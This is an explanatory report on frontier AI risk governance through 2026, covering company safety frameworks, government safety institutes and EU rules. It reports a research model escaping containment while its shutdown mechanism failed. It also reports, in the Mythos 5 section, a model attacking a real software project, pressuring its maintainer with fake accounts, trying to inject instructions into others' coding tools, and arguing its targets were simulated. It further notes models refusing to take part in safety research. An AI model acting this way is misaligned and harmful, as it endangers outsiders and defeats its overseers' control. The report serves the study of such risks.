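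Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, companies use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so a year's progress is a 9-fold gain (3 × 3). Because yearly gains multiply, companies moving at double the pace would make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. Doubling every researcher's productivity would not necessarily double the pace, since twice the input may not produce twice the progress.

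The threshold for AI research is much harder to test for than the biological one. A company can give people a model and see how well they plan a biological weapon, but it cannot rerun the past year without AI to see how much slower its research would have been. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research at the time. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

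The nonprofit METR, which was called ARC Evals when it worked with Britain's taskforce in 2023, judged that Anthropic's risk report from the same month did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

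The safeguards at this threshold are also less settled. Anthropic promises to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and have AI systems search them for signs of trouble, test its models' behavior systematically, and have at least one independent expert review its reports. The policy separately lists what the whole industry should be able to show, including a strong argument that nobody has trained the models, deliberately or by accident, to have dangerous goals. Anthropic commits to its own measures but says it cannot guarantee the result.

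### From one policy to sixteen signatures

The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, and OpenAI (2023) replied that it was developing a Preparedness Framework. It published the first version in December 2023. Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024, a few days before the next summit, in Seoul.

In Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. Four more companies joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately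 reduced them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

OpenAI (2025) reported its progress to the Paris summit, by which time its framework was more than a year old. Other signatories missed the deadline. In March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with published frameworks, out of twenty signatories. Only one company had published such a policy eighteen months earlier. Mistral, IBM and Zhipu were not on the list. Under the commitments, nobody could penalize latecomers or reject a weak framework.

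If a company follows its framework, both risks reach the third level of coverage, "tested for", at least for its own models. The fourth level requires a legal duty. A voluntary policy cannot create one, but EU and US state laws have since made frameworks mandatory for some developers.

### Who sets the thresholds

In established safety engineering, an organization first decides what likelihood and severity of harm it will accept. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that safety practices for frontier AI are often misaligned with this discipline and may undermine it. Anthropic's policy, for instance, calls for a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely but sets no maximum acceptable probability.

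The companies also make the final judgment themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They need approval from the board and from a trust that oversees the company only if their case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees the leaders.

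Companies can also change their own rules. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions, and the company deserves some credit for publishing a changelog that makes the revisions easy to trace. The first version required stricter safeguards for any model that could copy itself and keep itself running, as the runaway system did in the first section's example of loss of control. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded this threshold to a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing, because it had come to think that the ability, at the level first specified, did not justify the stricter safeguards. In the same revision it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic had missed the three-month deadline by three days, and it argued that the shorter interval led to rushed work.

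In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, the standard came into use with the launch of Claude Opus 4. The company reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger from amateurs making weapons came mostly from jailbreaks. That may well be right, but a company that narrows a standard just before it takes effect should expect suspicion.

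### The promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy said that its safety levels implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic removed that commitment when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026.

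Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained those risks. Anthropic would then delay until it was at least as careful as those competitors.

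Neither promise applies if several companies are closely matched and some of them are careless. Competition puts the most pressure on a company to cut corners in this situation, which Anthropic also uses to justify the rewrite. It argues that if one developer stopped while the others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do useful safety research on the most capable models. The company says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises do not cover.

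The case for promising to pause depends on whether a pause would influence anyone else. If competitors would take the company's customers and continue development, a unilateral pause would do little good, and the company might break its promise the first time it was tested. But a company that stops despite heavy losses also gives governments and rivals unusually good evidence that the danger is real. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would badly hurt the business, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it ever had to keep it. Critics complained that Anthropic's employees had for years presented the policy to outsiders as a binding commitment.

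These documents had addressed the competitor problem before. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found a similar condition in Anthropic's proposals and pointed out that the condition relaxes commitments and does nothing to reduce the damage if something goes wrong.

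### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice within six weeks. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then an unreleased model, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Another concern was an incident in which an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a security test. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also said it was rewriting its framework.

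The August pause was close to the procedure the frameworks describe. The company had set a threshold, found evidence that a model might be near it, and paused during development because its rules for the Critical level apply before release.

The second pause followed an accident. On 20 September a research model escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the mechanism for shutting it down also failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Its staff could evidently still halt the work, so the loss of control was partial and temporary.

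Three days before training resumed, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI conceded that AI could not yet match those industries' rigor.

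OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the new arrangements. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers that contain it. A central system can cut off a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Earlier frameworks had concentrated on what a model might do when customers used it, but these rules also cover what it might do to its developer before release.

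### Anthropic meets its threshold

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. It was less certain in a fuller, unpublished version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes that version's statement that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the unpublished version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

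METR could see the private version because it was conducting its own study inside the company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining performance data for released and unreleased models, computing budgets, staffing data and staff surveys, and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

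METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and results on them may be a poor guide to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster, so readers cannot check that evidence.

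In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls the company's early-warning threshold.

Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company relied on its expectations for later models and on "our overall rate of progress", not on evidence from the models it already had (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). On 9 November, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model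 and the filing is about where research is heading.

Anthropic had revised its definition of this threshold four months earlier, in July. Under the new definition, the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. For example, if AI progress would have fallen to half its old speed because other sources of improvement were running out, but AI assistance kept it at the old speed, then AI would have made progress twice as fast as it would otherwise have been. Anthropic would not count this, because it wants the threshold to mark the point at which improvement becomes self-reinforcing. The revision made the threshold harder to meet, but Anthropic still declared it met.

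When the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy calls for the security projects, logs and outside review described above, but meeting it does not by itself require the company to stop anything. Any delay depends on the two promises about competitors. In September, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had called on the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI likewise says it will advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. Both companies now describe slowing down mainly as something for the industry to do together, but neither framework includes a way to arrange it.

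### Assessors inside the companies

METR's study was an early example of embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out a plan to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

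Sunak and Hogarth said companies should not mark their own homework, and these assessors address that weakness. In the first months of the arrangement, they publicly disagreed with Anthropic's account of its own research, a conclusion no outsider could have reached from published documents. The assessors still cannot order a company to do anything, and when the company redacts most of the best evidence, the public has to take the assessors' word for what it showed.

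### What the frameworks leave out

A framework sets out how one company will prevent a disaster with its own models. Mengesha argues that these frameworks neglect what everyone should do if prevention fails. Suppose a model copies itself out of a company's systems but cannot improve itself further. The developer, cloud providers, other AI companies and several governments would all have decisions to make, and might be discussing them together for the first time. By contrast, the International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear authorities share a standard scale for classifying accidents.

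Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for specified scenarios, stating what they would do and what would trigger it. The registry would be used to find gaps and conflicts between the plans before a crisis. Companies have reason to resist, since preparation costs them money while the benefits go to everyone, and a vague plan leaves them more room to bargain with regulators and rivals. Companies also might not follow their plans, so Mengesha suggests that they post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act as they had said. OpenAI's November report has a section on incident response and disclosure, but one company's procedures cannot determine what the others will do.

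The list of risks also differs between companies. OpenAI has thresholds for cyberattacks, one of which contributed to its August pause, while the table of thresholds in Anthropic's policy has no row for cyberattacks. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main framework in 2025, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to match new laws in California and the EU, explicitly covers harmful manipulation and loss of control.

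Other harms fall almost entirely outside the frameworks. Mengesha mentions large-scale crime by AI agents and psychological damage to vulnerable people who talk to a model for months. The frameworks also leave out bias, privacy and misinformation. Anthropic says it wants to keep its policy focused on catastrophic risks and that other policies and research deal with other concerns. Job losses are perhaps the oddest omission. Anthropic puts great effort into measuring whether AI could replace its own researchers, because that would affect the pace of AI development, but its policy sets no threshold for AI replacing workers outside research.

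## Summits and government safety institutes after Bletchley

The assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI come from private organizations. Governments also run safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and study their risks but usually have no power to regulate. Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the first safety institute in November 2023. The United States announced the second that same week, inside its standards agency, NIST. Both still exist three years later, though each has a new name and the US institute has become much less open.

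### What a safety institute does

An institute has to negotiate access to models before testing them, since neither Britain nor the US federal government requires companies to hand them over. The US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on terms that cover testing before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testers want these versions because they can learn little from a model that refuses to answer about what it could do for someone who had stolen it or found a jailbreak.

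The staff then test the model. For misuse, they mostly need to know what it can do. To measure its hacking ability, for example, the British institute (UK AISI) asks it to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network called a "cyber range". For loss of control, they also need to know what the model would do without being asked. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that such tests must establish whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity. That is harder to measure, since a model may behave well only because it has noticed that it is being tested.

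The staff report their findings to the company, which can fix problems before release, and to their own government, which learns what attackers may soon be able to do. They may also publish some results.

Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, liken this work to crash-testing a car. The comparison fits the testing better than what happens afterwards. US road safety officials publish their crash data and set national standards, as ABC News notes in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). An AI institute that finds a serious danger can warn the company and the government, but it cannot keep the model off the market. Its work brings a risk only as far as the third level on the scale of coverage, "tested for".

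### The political reversal of 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. The US institute could still continue testing because its agreements with companies were voluntary and did not depend on the order.

Three weeks later France hosted the next summit in the series that had begun at Bletchley, which it had renamed the AI Action Summit and widened to cover innovation and economic opportunity. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies existential risk and attended the summit, was unhappy with it. He writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that delegates heard in the opening address that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. The presentations on company safety frameworks, which were due by this meeting, took place in sessions that participants had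 hastily arranged in hotels around the city.

Ó hÉigeartaigh admits that he and others in the AI safety community had misjudged the political mood, and his account is somewhat bitter that the summit wasn't what he had expected. But he also noticed little discussion of the harms AI was already causing. Critics of Bletchley had feared that catastrophic risks were taking attention from those harms. The Paris summit dropped catastrophic risks from its main program and gave most of the space to investment.

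The US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety", and attacked countries that wanted burdensome regulation. The Times reported that the US had insisted that the closing statement leave out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. The US still declined to sign it. Britain also declined, complaining that the text did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security".

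Days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, relaunched the American institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

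The international network of safety institutes also dropped the word "safety" from its name. Nine countries and the EU launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the US as chair. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its other members include Britain, Canada, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. Members compare methods and run joint tests on the same model, so that officials in one country can interpret results from another. The network has no authority over companies or its members. China does not belong to it but, as RUSI notes, has its own association, with testing centers in Beijing and Shanghai.

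### The British and American institutes in late 2026

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The US body changed its name again, from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The table compares it with the UK institute.

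| | UK AI Security Institute | US center (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated focus | Serious risks with security implications; its research also covers loss of control | "Demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons; foreign AI systems |
| Legal basis | Part of a government department, with no law of its own | Part of the Commerce Department; a bill to put it into law has passed a House committee |
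| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Access to models | By agreement, including before release | By agreement with five leading US developers, including before release |
| Publication | Continues to publish, including on its own failures | Stopped publishing its evaluations in 2026 |

The British figure is inferred from ABC News, which puts the American institute's budget at about an eighth of the British one's. The US, which has most of the leading AI companies, therefore spends far less than Britain on examining their models. Britain still gets good access to those models. Cavanaugh and Singer report that its institute was the only body outside the US to receive early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026.

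The US center has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped releasing its reports.

In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told ABC News that politicians might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could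 happen. While the reports stay unpublished, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether anyone has altered them.

### Which risks the institutes still test for

In the United States, misuse clearly remained a covered risk. In a June 2025 statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and to look into foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. The May 2026 agreements continued in this direction, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* presents them as a national security measure. MeriTalk reports that the center also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the administration's priorities.

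Loss of control is missing from Lutnick's list of "demonstrable" risks. It would have been hard to add in mid-2025, when nearly all the evidence for it came from laboratory tests. But the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still gave the center a part in a research program on interpreting and controlling AI systems. In September 2026, after a run of reports about AI systems eluding their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. The following month he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). American officials have become more interested in the risk again, but they have not made it a stated priority of the center, the only federal body that tests models. The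 center may still test for it in work it no longer publishes.

Britain's institute continued to cover both loss of control and misuse, even though its new name suggested a focus on misuse. Around the time of the renaming, Peter Kyle, by then the technology secretary, said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and had to be avoided no matter what. The institute's later research included work on this risk. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to take part in the research. In July 2026 the institute accidentally obtained much more worrying evidence.

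### Claude Mythos 5 and a real software project

That month the institute was testing seven models on one hacking challenge, with 122 runs across two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Staff had left internet access on so that the models could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. On the morning of 28 July the security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to find a piece of data in the simulated network, but it was attacking an open-source software project on the real internet.

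The model had submitted a malicious change to the project's code and created fake accounts to pressure the volunteer maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The model had also tried to trick other people's AI coding tools into running harmful instructions. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no harm from them, but UK AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

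The staff counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 acted this way in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The institute accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a configuration error had made the challenge appear unsolvable unless the model went beyond its limits. Nobody had told the model to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was watching the runs live. But in other runs, the model went outside its limits even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly. The loss of control was only partial, since staff could stop Mythos 5 as soon as they noticed the activity, but they didn't notice until three days after it started.

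During the attack, Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had mistaken real people for part of the test, better instructions might be enough to prevent a repeat. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) investigated whether it had made that mistake.

On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's record of its work into a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let the model continue with a simulated internet in place of the real one. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

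With about four insertions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 insertions. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models, all except Claude Opus 5.5, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do real harm.

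An honest mistake therefore looks unlikely, and the model's arguments are further evidence against one. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such files. The researchers compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue. Weaker Claude models made such arguments less often, so a lack of ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training had pushed the model too hard toward finishing its tasks, but could not confirm this because they had little information about how Anthropic trained it.

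The researchers also built 100 new simulated scenarios to measure how common the behavior was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. Four other models did so in 0.3 to 8 percent of runs, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The newer Claude models did this far less often than Mythos 5, but they had also become much better at recognizing the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behavior and how much from better recognition of the test. Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

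No government could have produced this study in 2023. The researchers could read each model's full chain of thought, the working text it writes before it answers, and they ran the models without the usual filters. Anthropic shared findings with them while doing its own analysis. The institute has since tightened its rules. Staff must now justify internet access for each test, and the institute is adding monitoring that can block a model during a run.

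### Diplomacy in 2026

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. A year earlier, Ó hÉigeartaigh had advised against trying to revive Bletchley's agenda there. He thought a meeting that combined extreme risks with growth, inclusion and present harms would dilute attention to all of them. He wanted a separate process for the most advanced models, beginning with the countries that had the most expertise.

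The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which Macron launched on 9 November 2026, partly shares that narrower focus. Ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but only six countries did, including France and Canada. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signers promised to warn one another of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They accepted no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and each company can presumably decide when testing is appropriate.

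The United States and China stayed out, although they had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Google and Meta also stayed out, although at Bletchley they had backed cooperation on government testing. France had hosted a summit in 2025 that sidelined safety, but 21 months later its president was collecting signatures for it.

Two weeks after the Paris Call, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked all countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). He cannot require any country to take part. In Paris the US had objected even to a mention of the United Nations, so a framework negotiated at the UN would probably have to start without the country where most of the leading AI developers are based.

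### What survived changes of government

Britain has had three prime ministers from two parties since the summer of 2024, and the institute has outlasted two of them. This was a fairly gentle test of its durability, because Labour had wanted more done about AI risk and its ministers already approved of the institute they inherited. In opposition, Labour had also called for binding rules, but it had yet to introduce them when Ritchie and colleagues wrote their history in 2025.

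The American case is more informative, because Trump came to office hostile to his predecessor's AI policy. His administration ended the duty to report, and the testing center later stopped publishing, but he kept the center and extended its agreements from two companies to five. Cost and convenience probably explain much of this. The center takes up a tiny part of the federal budget and cannot block anyone's product, so companies have little reason to oppose it. OpenAI has even called for the center to receive more money and support. The reporting duty was compulsory for companies, and Trump needed only to sign an order to end it.

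Work on misuse was also easier to carry over from one administration to the next than work on loss of control. A president who dislikes the phrase "AI safety" still wants to know whether a foreign government or a terrorist could use a model to attack a power grid, and he already has agencies responsible for such threats. Loss of control involves no foreign enemy, and there were few real cases of it before the incidents of 2026. In Britain, work on loss of control may have survived because ministers took the risk seriously and the institute already employed people who studied it. A law would protect this work better, since a future minister could move those staff to other subjects.

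Supporters of the US center in Congress are trying to protect it by establishing it in law. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would do so and give the center $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million. He also proposed lifting a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. He withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The $20 million is about a quarter of the British institute's current budget.

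## The EU's general-purpose AI rules and US state laws

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to manage catastrophic risks, while Britain and the US federal government rely on voluntary agreements with companies. The EU's AI Act carries by far the largest fines. In December 2026 the European Commission was reportedly preparing its first formal cases about advanced models, against two companies whose AI agents had escaped from tests.

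### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 draft placed its strict requirements on particular uses of AI, such as hiring, so they didn't cover a model with no particular use. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version with a separate article on foundation models, which would require developers to find and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy before selling a model.

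Parliament and the member states then had to agree on a single text. By the autumn their negotiators were working on a plan with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most powerful. In November, less than three weeks after endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, the French, German and Italian governments opposed the plan in a joint paper. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", without penalties at first, and argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

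They were partly protecting Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, start-ups that hoped to compete with the American companies and had lobbied against binding rules on models. The argument for regulating uses also had some merit, since the same model can be harmless in a recipe app and dangerous when used by someone with a laboratory. But when a member of the public asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, the company that built the model may be the only business a rule could apply to.

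The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. They kept the heavier duties for the most powerful models. They also kept codes, but as a way for companies to show that they are meeting binding duties. Open-source developers got exemptions from some transparency rules, though not for the most powerful models. The Act became law on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect a year later. It still sorts AI systems into four levels of risk by use, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes, and the rules for general-purpose models are in a separate chapter.

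### Which models fall under the heavier rules

The heavier duties apply to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a "significant impact on the Union market", through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model to all the products other companies build on it.

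High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as models improve. A dangerous model can fall below the threshold if older models could do the same harm.

The Act mentions weapons and loss of control in recital 110, not in the definition. The recital is part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but imposes no duties of its own. It refers to "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control", repeating almost word for word a phrase from the Bletchley Declaration, which was issued less than a year before the Act became law. The recital also mentions models that copy themselves.

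Nobody can be sure before training whether a model will match the most advanced ones, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026 but left that threshold unchanged, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* shows.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for estimating the computation behind a typical large language model:

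C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text it learns from. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just over the threshold. With 8 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10²⁴, just under it. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold. Because companies plan their computing power in advance, the notification may be due before training has finished.

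The company must also count later fine-tuning and the computation it uses to generate private training data, including data it discards. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger model whose answers it uses to teach a smaller one. A small model taught by a very capable one might therefore stay under the threshold while acquiring some dangerous abilities. The Commission can still place such a model in the systemic-risk class by its own decision.

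A company whose model crosses the threshold can contest the classification by arguing that the model is not among the most advanced, but not by arguing that safeguards have made it harmless. The European Commission considers that, even with safeguards, such a model still poses systemic risks, which the developer must keep assessing and reducing.

The threshold may already be too low. The experts who drafted the EU's safety code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than computing power and give companies a quick way to contest the presumption. Otherwise, a small office would have to divide its attention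 among many models far behind the frontier.

### The duties and the Code of Practice

Under Article 55, developers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

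These duties are too general for an engineer to work from, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice. Following it is voluntary, but a company that does not has to show the Commission that it meets the duties in some other adequate way. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list four risks that every signatory must assess:

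| Specified risk | Core of the definition |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | "enabling chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents" |
| Loss of control | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |
| Cyber offence | "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems" |
| Harmful manipulation | "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" |

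The Code is much more specific about loss of control than the British summit paper of 2023. It lists several ways people could lose control, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and AI that creates or improves other AI by itself. The entries on weapons and cyberattacks cover catastrophic misuse, and both include helping people carry out attacks they could not have managed before.

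CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, stresses that companies must always assess these four risks. That removes some of the freedom companies had when they wrote their own frameworks. For example, a signatory must assess the risk of cyberattacks, which Anthropic's table of thresholds leaves out. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, using a long list of examples that includes discrimination, the concentration of power, and risks to privacy, mental health and economic security. But they decide for themselves which of these other risks their models pose.

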